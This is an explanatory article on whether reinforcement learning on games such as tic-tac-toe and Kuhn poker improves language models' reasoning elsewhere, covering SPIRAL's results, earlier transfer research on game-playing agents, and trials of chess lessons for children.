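# Does reinforcement learning on games improve a language model's reasoning and planning elsewhere?

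## What transfer from games means and how a language model is trained on a game

Game training applies reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The reward comes from the game's score or result. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that models trained on simple games also do better on mathematics and other reasoning tests that were not part of the training. Such an effect is usually called transfer, meaning a change in performance, caused by training, on tasks absent from that training. How far transfer reaches is unsettled. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the reach of reinforcement learning beyond its training domain as actively debated.

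Evidence from specialist agents appears to conflict with evidence from language models. Specialist agents, trained from scratch to play one game or a small set of games, carried little skill from one game to another, but language models reportedly improve in subjects with no visible connection to the game they trained on. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a trading game, and its average score over eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports gains in mathematics after training on the arcade game Snake and a game about rotated objects.

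*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) points out, however, that an agent in the standard setting begins with random behaviour. The only skill it can bring to a new task is therefore what an earlier task taught it. A language model, by contrast, has already processed a great deal of algebra before its first game. Game training might change how readily the model uses that material rather than carry a poker skill into algebra, so the conflict may be only apparent.

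### Language models and checkable rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets the network's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large base model was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline about internet gambling and the calendar of 2009. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

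The base model had already learned the fact but did not reliably state it and stop. This matters for every result on game training, because scores on a test that counts only finished answers can rise when a model learns only to state its answer and stop.

After pretraining, a language model can be trained further with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates given examples token by token. It can also be trained with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own responses and a score determines which become more probable. Narvekar and colleagues describe the general reinforcement learning problem: an agent observes a state, picks an action according to a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each state), and tries to collect as much reward as possible before the episode ends. With a language model, the network is the policy and the text it writes is the action.

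The score can come from human preferences, but for mathematics and code a program can compute it. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for this later training, replaced the learned model of human preferences with a function that checks the answer, and named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A plainer term is "checkable reward", meaning a reward that a program can compute, such as one for a correct answer, a passed test or a won game.

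*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much a checkable reward can improve a base model. DeepSeek's researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and had the model write out its reasoning step by step before answering. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can build on earlier ones. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in their proper places, but not on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and the written reasoning grew longer.

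However, a checkable reward requires a standard to check answers against. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics problems because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct, and graded the remaining problems against reference answers. A game needs no answer key because its rules determine who has won. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for using games, but concede that it replaces dependence on human-made problems with dependence on well-designed games.

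### One turn of a text game

Kuhn poker, one of the games Liu and colleagues used for training, is small enough to follow in full. The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players receives one card, and the third card stays out of play. The players can check, bet, call or fold, and a match covers several hands.

Suppose the model has the Jack and its opponent has just bet. The program that runs the game turns this into text giving the rules, the model's card and the current position. The text also lists the earlier actions, which are the only evidence about the opponent's hidden card. The model then writes a reply in two marked parts. One part contains reasoning, such as "The Jack loses to both other cards, so calling loses two chips and folding loses one." The other contains only the move, "fold". The program extracts the move, updates the game and passes the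 new position to the other player. Some replies contain no valid move. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 360 tasks drawn from games and presented as text, such a reply uses up the turn without effect.

In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the program rewards the model only at the end of a match, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. That one number applies to everything the model wrote during the match, so it can't be used to tell which moves were sound. The model may make a sound fold with the Jack in a match it goes on to lose, or a reckless call in one it wins. Sound moves can be distinguished only over many matches, because they occur more often in the wins.

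### How the result changes the model

The rule that turns results into changes of the parameters is the policy gradient. In words: play a game, compare the result with the usual result, and if it was better, adjust the parameters so that everything the model wrote in that game becomes slightly more probable. If it was worse, adjust them the other way. In a simplified form of Liu and colleagues' equation,

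$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad A(\tau) = R(\tau) - b.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the expected reward, and $\tau$ for one complete game. At turn $t$, the model receives the text $s_t$ and writes $y_t$, its whole reply. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of that reply. The advantage $A$ is the final result $R$ minus a baseline $b$, which is an estimate of the usual result. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the reply more likely, and the advantage determines how far the parameters move along it and whether they move forwards or backwards.

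One way to get a baseline is to play several games from the same task and average the results. If four games end in three wins and a loss, scored 1, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.5. Subtracting it from each result gives an advantage of 0.5 for each win and −1.5 for the loss, so the single loss has three times the weight of each win in the update. Creus Castanyer and colleagues use this calculation unchanged, while *DeepSeek-R1* also divides by the standard deviation of the group. Practical versions add terms that limit how much a single update can change the model.

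If the model won all four games, or lost all four, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Self-play, in which a model plays against itself or its earlier versions, is useful partly because an opponent of roughly equal strength keeps the results mixed.

The reply $y_t$ deserves a closer look, because it has two components, the reasoning $c_t$ and the move $a_t$. The model writes the reasoning first, so the log-probability splits into a sum:

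$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid s_t) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, c_t).$$

The same advantage multiplies both the reasoning term and the move term, so a win makes the winning moves and the reasoning before them more probable. Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that reasoning tokens and action tokens share one learning signal in their training. By the end of Liu and colleagues' training, the model was writing about 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn and only a handful for the move, so reasoning made up nearly all the text that the update acted on.

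Training on a game could affect a language model's reasoning elsewhere because the model uses the same parameters for both. The parameters that produce "Case 1: fold; Case 2: call" in a poker hand also produce case distinctions in algebra. If listing cases helps the model win at poker, training makes it more likely to list cases, and nothing in the formula limits that change to poker. A specialist agent that outputs only moves has no such written reasoning to reinforce.

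The formula also doesn't guarantee that the useful part of the reasoning will transfer. When a model wins because it was dealt a King, training reinforces whatever it wrote beforehand, sensible or not. Training on puzzles could also improve a model's mathematics scores without improving its reasoning, because puzzles and mathematics tests both require it to finish in time and state its answer in the expected form. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a study of training on logic puzzles, concludes a little too quickly that if a model sees no mathematics after pretraining and still improves at it, the improvement must come from abstract operations that puzzles and mathematics share.

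### A ladder of transfer

"Transfer" can mean anything from playing a new hand of the same poker game to negotiating. Claims about transfer are easier to compare when they are ranked by how much the new task differs from the training games. The examples below suppose a model trained on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker.

| Rung | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of the same game | The deal or the position | A fresh hand of Kuhn poker |
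| Harder variants | The size of the game | Tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board |
| Other games | The rules | Snake, or a dice game |
| Short reasoning problems | No moves and no opponent; one question, one answer | A competition problem in algebra |
| Planning tasks | A goal outside any game, reached through many dependent actions | Repairing a software fault by editing files and running tests |
| Open-ended strategy | No given rules, no fixed list of moves, other parties with aims of their own | Negotiating a long supply contract |

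Transfer is near when the new task is similar to the training game, such as a larger board or a related game, and far when it is dissimilar, such as algebra after training on poker. Open-ended strategy requires strategic competence, which here means skill at pursuing a goal over many steps, under uncertainty and against or among other agents, when nobody has supplied the rules.

The rungs lead towards strategic competence and are not ordered by similarity to the game. Repairing software is more like playing a board game than solving an equation is, because early actions change what is possible later. An algebra problem gives all its information at the start and does not change as the solver works. A gain in algebra therefore does not establish a gain in planning, and a model could show either without the other. Even a test that covers many tasks may sit low on the ladder. Creus Castanyer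 and colleagues trained one model on 100 different tasks and tested it on new instances of the same tasks, leaving tests on unseen tasks from their collection for later work.

### Two measures of gain

When a game-trained model scores higher on a mathematics test, there are two quantities to ask for. One is the gain over the untrained model, meaning the score after game training minus the score of the same model before it. The other is the gain over the same effort spent on another kind of training. This requires a second copy of the original model, an equal amount of training on something else, and a subtraction:

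$$\Delta_{\text{untrained}} = S_{\text{game}} - S_{\text{untrained}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{other}} = S_{\text{game}} - S_{\text{other}}.$$

Research on transfer between reinforcement-learning tasks made a similar distinction long before language models were trained on games. Narvekar and colleagues call the immediate improvement on a new task the jumpstart, which is close to the gain over the untrained model. They also distinguish weak transfer, which ignores the time spent training on the earlier task, from strong transfer, which includes it. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds the ratio of final performance with transfer to final performance without it. Liu and colleagues gave their game-trained models no practice on the reasoning tests, so their main figures measure the jumpstart, and they acknowledge that a little such practice might have revealed more.

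A model's gain over its untrained version can be much larger than its gain over a copy trained on another task. In an invented example, a base model answers 40 of 100 mathematics questions correctly. After 400 updates on poker and tic-tac-toe, it answers 52. A second copy of the base model answers 51 after 400 updates on unscrambling words. Game training therefore gains twelve questions over the untrained model but only one over word-unscrambling, a difference indistinguishable from chance on a test of this length. In the transcripts for most of the newly solved questions, the base model had already found the right number but kept writing until it reached the length limit. Both kinds of training rewarded replies that came to an end, and both fixed this problem. Transfer did take place, because game training improved the mathematics score, but the improvement didn't depend on anything specific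 to games.

A near-zero gain over other training does not always count against games. If the second copy had trained on mathematics problems and scored 51, the same one-question difference would mean that training on games had improved mathematics scores about as much as training on mathematics, a remarkable result. The gain can't be interpreted without knowing what the other training was.

"The same effort" also needs a definition. A match takes several replies and a mathematics problem takes one, so equal numbers of updates can involve unequal amounts of text and computing time. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that, on a collection of short reasoning problems, game training gained 7.44 percentage points over the untrained model and 1.19 over training on mathematics. They matched the learning rate and the number of episodes per update, but not the token limits. The game-trained model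 had up to 4,096 tokens for each of many turns, while the mathematics-trained model had up to 32,768 for a single reply. Each model also comes from one training run, so it is unclear whether a difference as small as 1.19 points would appear again if the training were repeated.

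## Earlier evidence from game-playing agents and human players

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with a single algorithm. It started from random play and was given only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and lost none of the games in their 100-game match. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, so each network's skill was specific to its game.

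AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the game's result. A search procedure uses both to play out possible continuations, and returns improved move probabilities $\pi_a$. The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result $z$ of 1, 0 or −1. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, training then reduces

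$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

The formula contains nothing specific to chess. Its first part moves the estimate towards the actual result, and its second part moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search.

The network's inputs and outputs, however, fit only one board. A chess position enters as 119 eight-by-eight grids of numbers, each recording a fact such as where the player's knights stand, and the network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves. A Go position enters as 17 nineteen-by-nineteen grids, and there are 362 moves. A chess network therefore can't take a Go position as input. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a trained shogi network can't play Go well. Silver and colleagues started every network from random values, so their results don't show whether chess training would have given a head start in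 shogi.

### Transfer between Atari games

Games for the Atari 2600 console make a head start easier to measure, because an agent sees every game as screen images and acts through the same joystick. Even so, most researchers trained a separate agent for each game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes early attempts at transfer as limited to about a dozen games, which tended to be similar to one another.

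Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, measured transfer between less similar games. They trained a column of layers on one game, then froze its parameters. For each new game, they added a column whose layers also received input from the earlier columns. The new column could learn to use or ignore that input without changing the earlier ones.

The earlier games were Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, and the later ones were twelve others picked at random. Rusu and colleagues averaged the score over the whole of training on the later game and expressed it as a percentage of the average for a network trained on that game alone, so 110 means 10 per cent higher. This measures how quickly an agent learns a new game, which is a weaker test than whether it plays well at first sight. The table gives medians, some from an easier experiment in which the later games were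 altered versions of Pong, for instance mirrored or with a white background.

| Network | Altered versions of Pong | Different Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on an earlier game, then only its output layer retrained | 7 | 21 |
| Trained on an earlier game, then all layers retrained | 160 | 110 |
| Two columns, the first filled with random values | 131 | 95 |
| Two columns, the first trained on an earlier game | 169 | 112 |
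| Four columns, three of them trained on earlier games | not tested | 116 |

Training on one version of Pong helped a lot with learning another version. The median benefit between different games was only 10 to 16 per cent, even though each figure averages the best three of 25 runs. The progressive networks learned faster than a network trained from scratch on eight of the twelve games and slower on two. Ordinary retraining of all layers helped on only five.

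The network with a random first column is a useful control because it has the extra size but no experience of any game. It scored 131 on the altered versions of Pong, so part of the improvement there came from the larger network. It scored 95 on the different Atari games, which suggests that the small benefit there came from earlier play.

Rusu and colleagues also examined which layers the new column relied on. After a switch from Pong to mirrored Pong, the network reused the early layers that detect the ball and paddle. It had to relearn most of the later layer that turns their positions into a move, so much of what carried over was visual processing. In the different Atari games, results were worst when the new column depended entirely on the old visual features and learned none of its own.

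Training on several games at once didn't remove the difficulty of transferring to new ones. Rusu and colleagues describe an earlier method, Actor-Mimic, which trained one network on several Atari games and then continued training it on new ones. The network learned some of the new games faster, but not others. A later system, the multi-game decision transformer, learned from more than 50 million steps of Atari play. According to *REGENT* (2024), a paper on agents for unfamiliar environments, the transformer needed another million steps to adapt to a game it hadn't seen. Transfer is more dependable between versions of one game. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) found significant improvements when agents moved between modified versions of the same Atari game, both with and without further training.

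### New levels of the same game

Moving to a new level of a familiar game is the smallest step in transfer, and specialist agents often failed at that too. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple game called CoinRun to study this. A character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, and touching any obstacle is fatal. A program generates the levels, so one agent could practise on 100 levels and another on 16,000 before both were tested on levels that neither had seen. All agents trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

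| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

In the game CoinRun, an agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new ones, because it had largely memorised its training levels. The gap closed only after the agent trained on thousands of levels, and in a game of random mazes this took roughly 100,000. The CoinRun experiment was repeated five times and the maze experiment three times, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

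Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones. In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, much as they do in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests in a shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A high Atari score could therefore reflect a memorised route, which would leave little skill to transfer.

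All 16 Procgen games have the same controls and image format, but these experiments trained and tested each agent within a single game, so they are no evidence about transfer between games. They do show that whether an agent learns a game or memorises its levels depends largely on variety in training. A language model trained on tic-tac-toe could also memorise the game, which has only a few thousand positions, so a high win rate doesn't show that the model has learned to look ahead.

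### Agents trained on very large sets of tasks

DeepMind's XLand experiments greatly increased the variety, and the agents did transfer what they learned. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, objects and goals. A goal consists of one or more simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. In hide-and-seek, each player's goal is a single relation. The seeker must see the opponent, and the hider must stay out of sight. The agent receives an encoded version of its goal and a first-person view of the world.

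The agent trained on 700,000 of these games. A filter removed tasks that the agent had already mastered and tasks on which it did no better than random actions. On tasks outside the training set, the final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of cases, and in every task that people could solve. It could play versions of capture the flag even though it had not trained on that game.

Earning "some reward" is a weak test, because the agent only had to satisfy its goal for one of 900 time steps. But on a set of tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, it averaged at least 65 per cent of the best possible score. About half an hour of further training on a new task could also greatly improve its performance, whereas an agent starting from scratch often failed completely. Earlier training helped much more here than Rusu and colleagues found it did between Atari games.

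*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor, the Adaptive Agent. DeepMind's researchers added hidden rules to XLand that can make two objects vanish or turn into something else when they come together. The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its parameters don't change between attempts. To do well on the last attempt, it has to use the earlier ones to find out how the objects behave, so training rewards experimentation.

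The researchers trained the agent on tasks from a pool of 25 billion and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It improved with further attempts on more than 80 per cent of them. On 30 handwritten tasks, its scores rose about as steeply as those of human players, or more steeply, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. Variety helped, as it did in CoinRun. Agents trained on the full pool did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million.

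The Adaptive Agent failed a handwritten task that people could solve, in which a player had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Unlike AlphaZero, the XLand agents transferred skill between games with different goals and rules. But every XLand task has the same controls, physics and kinds of object, so an agent never has to work out what its own actions do.

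DeepMind's Gato covered a wider range of tasks but had less practice at adapting. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports that this single network reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, and matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. It learned by imitating recorded examples rather than by reinforcement learning. The specialist agents that produced its Atari examples played better than it did.

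A network that performs hundreds of tasks might have learned each as a separate skill, so testing for transfer requires a new game. *REGENT* reports that Gato struggled with an unseen Atari game even after further training on it, regardless of what data it had been trained on before. Gato's developers attributed this to differences between Atari games in their visuals, controls and strategy. JAT, an open-source counterpart, didn't improve meaningfully after training on a few demonstrations from an unfamiliar environment.

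### Why the skill stayed in the game

AlphaZero's networks were hard to transfer between games because their inputs and outputs fitted one board. A shared format isn't enough for transfer, though. Every Atari game supplies an image and accepts joystick moves, but the same move means different things in different games, steering a submarine in one and a paddle in another.

A specialist agent also lacks knowledge of the world outside its games. A person new to Seaquest recognises a submarine and guesses that it will need air. A network that began with random parameters can interpret the screen using only what it learned from earlier games, and it may have played only Pong.

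Specialist agents also lack a language that can describe different games in the same terms. Pong and Breakout both require the player to hit a ball with a paddle, but Pong's layout is vertical and Breakout's is horizontal. Rusu and colleagues call this a potentially insurmountable difference at the level of visual features. The sentence "move the paddle to where the ball will arrive" applies to both games. XLand arguably had a very small language of this kind, because relations such as "near" and "hold" kept their meaning from one coded goal to the next.

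A pretrained language model changes all three conditions. Text is its input and output for every task, and pretraining gives it knowledge of both submarines and algebra. Its written reasoning can also include the same useful step when it plays a card game and when it solves an equation. DeepMind later built SIMA 2, an agent for 3D games, on a pretrained model.

None of this guarantees that a skill will transfer to other tasks. Gato was trained partly on ordinary text, but it did not write out its reasoning before acting. More recently, *Gym-V* (2026) introduced a collection of visual tasks for training and testing models, and compared models before and after training. For tasks with a single question and answer, training on one broad category often improved performance in others. Training on games with many turns had limited benefits for other games, and training on FrozenLake made a model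 worse at 2048.

A specialist agent has only its game skill to draw on, so it would be very odd for it to improve at a distant task without also improving at a similar game. A language model also has its pretraining, so it could improve at algebra without improving at a similar game. The failures of specialist agents are therefore weak evidence against the reported gains in mathematics, but better evidence against assuming that skill at one game will transfer to another.

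### Chess lessons and mathematics

Children who learn chess already have a language and years of experience outside the game. If these were enough for far transfer, chess lessons should improve their schoolwork. *Play to Generalize*, which trained a model on Snake, cites research on human players as part of its motivation, so the strength of that research also matters here.

Chess lessons appear to improve young people's academic and cognitive skills. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who received chess lessons and 2,433 who didn't. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, enough to place a typical chess pupil above about 63 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading. Courses of at least 25 hours had larger effects than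 shorter ones, as one would expect if the lessons caused the gains.

Almost all these studies, however, compared chess pupils with a passive control group, meaning children who received nothing new. Chess pupils got an unfamiliar activity and often an enthusiastic instructor, and their teachers may have expected them to improve. Any of these could raise test scores, even if the activity weren't chess. An active control group would do another new activity for the same number of hours, so that both groups had the novelty and attention. Sala and Gobet found no study that combined tests before and after the lessons, full random assignment, and both kinds of control group. The one study with a placebo group tested visual and spatial skills and found no difference between that group and the chess players.

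In response, Sala and Gobet ran two experiments with both kinds of control group (*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*). In the first, some pupils learned chess, others learned checkers, and the rest had their usual lessons. The second replaced checkers with Go. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in mathematical problem solving. The second was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the first had more than 200 pupils and should probably have detected an effect as large as the one estimated in the meta-analysis.

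The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, published a much larger experiment in 2016. Researchers randomly assigned 100 primary schools either to give pupils aged nine and ten about 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as usual. National test results a year after the lessons ended showed practically no difference in mathematics, even though comparison with a passive control should have favoured chess. The trial is strong evidence against a lasting effect, but it doesn't rule out a short-lived benefit that faded before the test.

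Meta-analyses of chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises found smaller effects in better-designed studies. Researchers still disagree about video games. Bediou and colleagues (2018) found that training on action games, such as fast shooting games, improved perception, attention and related skills by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet (2018) examined video games more broadly and found little or no effect on cognitive ability.

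The groups disagree partly because they combined different types of game and different abilities. Action games demand fast visual attention, so doing better on a laboratory test of attention is nearer transfer than doing better in mathematics. Averaging over many types of game and many abilities could hide a real effect of action games on attention. Even the more favourable result would not show that playing games improves mathematics.

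### Control groups for language models

In experiments on language models, the passive control is the model before game training, and the active control is a second copy given an equal amount of other training. A gain over the passive control can come partly from more complete or better-formatted answers, just as chess pupils' gain over an ordinary class comes partly from the novelty of the lessons.

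Sala and Gobet compared chess with other board games, so their experiments would miss any benefit that chess and checkers share. Comparing training on poker with training on Sudoku would likewise miss any benefit that games and puzzles share. An experiment on models can include several controls with little extra work. One copy of the model might train on a different game, a second on mathematics, and a third on a simple task that rewards only correct formatting.

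Delayed tests need more adaptation for language models, because a model's parameters change with further training but not while it sits unused. The closest equivalent of the English trial's one-year delay is to give the game-trained model and its control the same later training, for example on mathematics problems, and then test both again. If the difference between them disappears, game training gave the model an early advantage that ordinary training would have provided anyway. That might still save computing time, but it would not lastingly improve the model's ability.

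Researchers who train models can start every condition from an identical copy, which researchers who study children can't do. But they often train only one copy per condition, and adding test questions doesn't make up for too few training runs. Adding pupils doesn't make up for too few schools for a similar reason: pupils in one school share teachers and circumstances, which is why the English trial used 100 schools.

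## Experiments with self-play on text games

In 2024 Cheng and colleagues presented SPAG, an early attempt to improve a language model's reasoning through self-play. Their model played Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which one player knows a secret word and tries to make the other say it unwittingly. SPAG used only this game and, as Liu and colleagues note, updated the model offline, from a stock of finished games instead of games its current version was playing. Liu and colleagues' method, SPIRAL, trains on three games and updates the model after every new batch, so the opponent improves whenever the model does.

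### One model in both roles

SPIRAL uses tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. In Simple Negotiation, two players hold goods such as wood and gold but value them differently, and each tries to increase the value of its own goods by trading. The same network plays both sides, and its role is given in the prompt. Training lasted 400 updates of 128 samples each and took about 25 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

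The two roles are rarely equal. The first player has an advantage in tic-tac-toe, and the players in Kuhn poker have different information when they act. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a single baseline for both would stay near zero, and a first mover that won as expected would seem to have done unusually well. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average of results for each game and role, which they call role-conditioned advantage estimation:

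$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p(\tau), \qquad A_{G,p}(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_{G,p}.$$

Here $G$ is the game, $p$ is the player, $R_p(\tau)$ is that player's result in game $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the decay, set at 0.95, which controls how slowly the average moves. Suppose the first mover's baseline in tic-tac-toe is 0.30. After a win, the baseline rises to 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335, and the advantage is 1 − 0.335 = 0.665. After a loss, the baseline falls to 0.235, and the advantage is −1.235. An expected win therefore has about half the weight of a surprising loss. For a second mover with a baseline of −0.30, the advantage is 1.235 for a win and −0.665 for a loss.

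These numbers are close to the training results. By the last update, the first player was winning 62.4 per cent of self-play games and the second 37.6 per cent, which corresponds to baselines of about 0.25 and −0.25.

The algorithm updates the baseline before subtracting it, so a small part of each result is subtracted from itself. Substituting the first formula into the second gives $A = \alpha(R - b_{\text{old}})$. Updating first therefore makes every advantage 5 per cent smaller and has no other effect.

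Separate baselines were essential. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost nothing after about 200 updates. The model kept playing, but its replies contained only a move and an empty reasoning section. Its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent, and its general reasoning score from 44 to 40 per cent. A model can evidently learn to play these games without writing any reasoning, and it then learns nothing useful for mathematics.

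### Scores before and after training

Liu and colleagues tested several models on eight benchmarks. Six cover mathematics, including AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC-23, which are drawn from American competitions. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The table gives average scores in per cent. The middle column is for copies trained by supervised fine-tuning on expert games (25,000 games in the main comparison).

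| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

The last row needs a correction. The paper gives Qwen3-4B-Instruct an average of 74.10 before training and 75.91 after, but the eight scores it lists average 74.3 before and 75.3 after. The gain is therefore about 1.0 point rather than 1.8, and three of the eight scores fell.

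Self-play improved every model's average, but the three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points and the other three only 1 to 2. The DeepSeek model may have had less room to improve because it had already trained on reasoning problems. Llama's gain of only 2.0 points must have another explanation, because Llama started lower than any other model. Octothinker started about two points higher than Llama and gained 8.0.

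Nobody had yet trained the three base models to follow instructions, and a record of the training games suggests why that matters. At the start, the model wrote an average of 4,061 tokens of reasoning per turn, and games lasted an average of 1.69 moves. Nobody can win tic-tac-toe in fewer than five moves, so many of these games must have ended because a player failed to make a valid move. By update 128, the model wrote 1,609 tokens per turn and games lasted 7.63 moves. It had learned to finish its reasoning and give a usable answer, which would help on any of the eight tests. Later training improved more than this, at least in the games. The model's win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 28.5 per cent at update 128 to 67.4 per cent at update 400.

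The GPQA and MMLU-Pro prompts included worked examples for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base but not for the trained versions. Worked examples usually help a base model, so this difference probably makes the reported gain on those two tests too small, if anything.

Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base with three random seeds. Self-play averaged 44.5 with a spread of 0.5, and imitation averaged 39.6 with a spread of 0.4, so chance in a single training run doesn't explain the result. Few studies of game training include such repeats.

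### Imitation, fixed opponents and mathematics

Supervised fine-tuning on games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 5.7 points, more than half the gain from self-play. The games came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, playing against itself. Doubling their number to about 52,000 added nothing. Training on these games also teaches the smaller model the larger one's general way of setting out an argument, so the 5.7 points can't all be attributed to the game content. Self-play still improved the smaller model more than imitation did.

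Liu and colleagues also replaced self-play with fixed opponents in Kuhn poker. Training collapsed against a random player that always made legal moves. The model could earn a positive reward only by producing a legal move on every turn, and the chance of that falls quickly as the match gets longer. If half of its replies were legal, it would get through five turns about 3 per cent of the time.

Language-model opponents sometimes made illegal moves, so the learner won occasionally and had something to learn from. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from zero at update 16 to 62.5 per cent at update 384, but its average on the reasoning tests was 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0. The average was 29.6 after training against a Mistral model and 43.4 after self-play on the same poker game.

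This result is the study's best evidence against the idea that any practice in giving valid answers would have produced the gains, because a model can't beat Gemini at poker most of the time without giving valid answers. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a fixed opponent lets the learner exploit one set of weaknesses, while self-play forces it to keep adapting. But the gap was smaller in an earlier version of their paper. There, the model trained against Gemini scored only 5 points below the self-play model in mathematics and 3 points below it in general reasoning, which put it a few points above the untrained model on both.

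The choice of games had a less consistent effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that each game develops a different skill and that the skills combine.

| Games used in training | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Simple Negotiation | 40.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 |
| Kuhn poker | 43.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 41.3 |
| All three | 44.5 |

Adding tic-tac-toe to poker lowered the score by 2.1 points, and adding negotiation to the pair raised it by 3.2, although negotiation was the weakest game on its own. This pattern wouldn't appear if skills simply accumulated. The row for tic-tac-toe may have been measured more coarsely than the others, because its scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC-23 (10.0, 13.3 and 55.0) all correspond to whole numbers of problems, while most of the other rows include scores that correspond to fractions of a problem. The safest reading is that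 poker alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement and that the ranking of the other combinations is uncertain.

The comparison with mathematics training is more favourable to games. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's overall score to 46.0, 1.5 points above game training. On the six mathematics tests, the untrained model averaged 32.4, the game-trained model 42.9 and the mathematics-trained model 44.6. Training on tic-tac-toe, poker and trading games therefore produced about 86% of the improvement from mathematics training on these tests.

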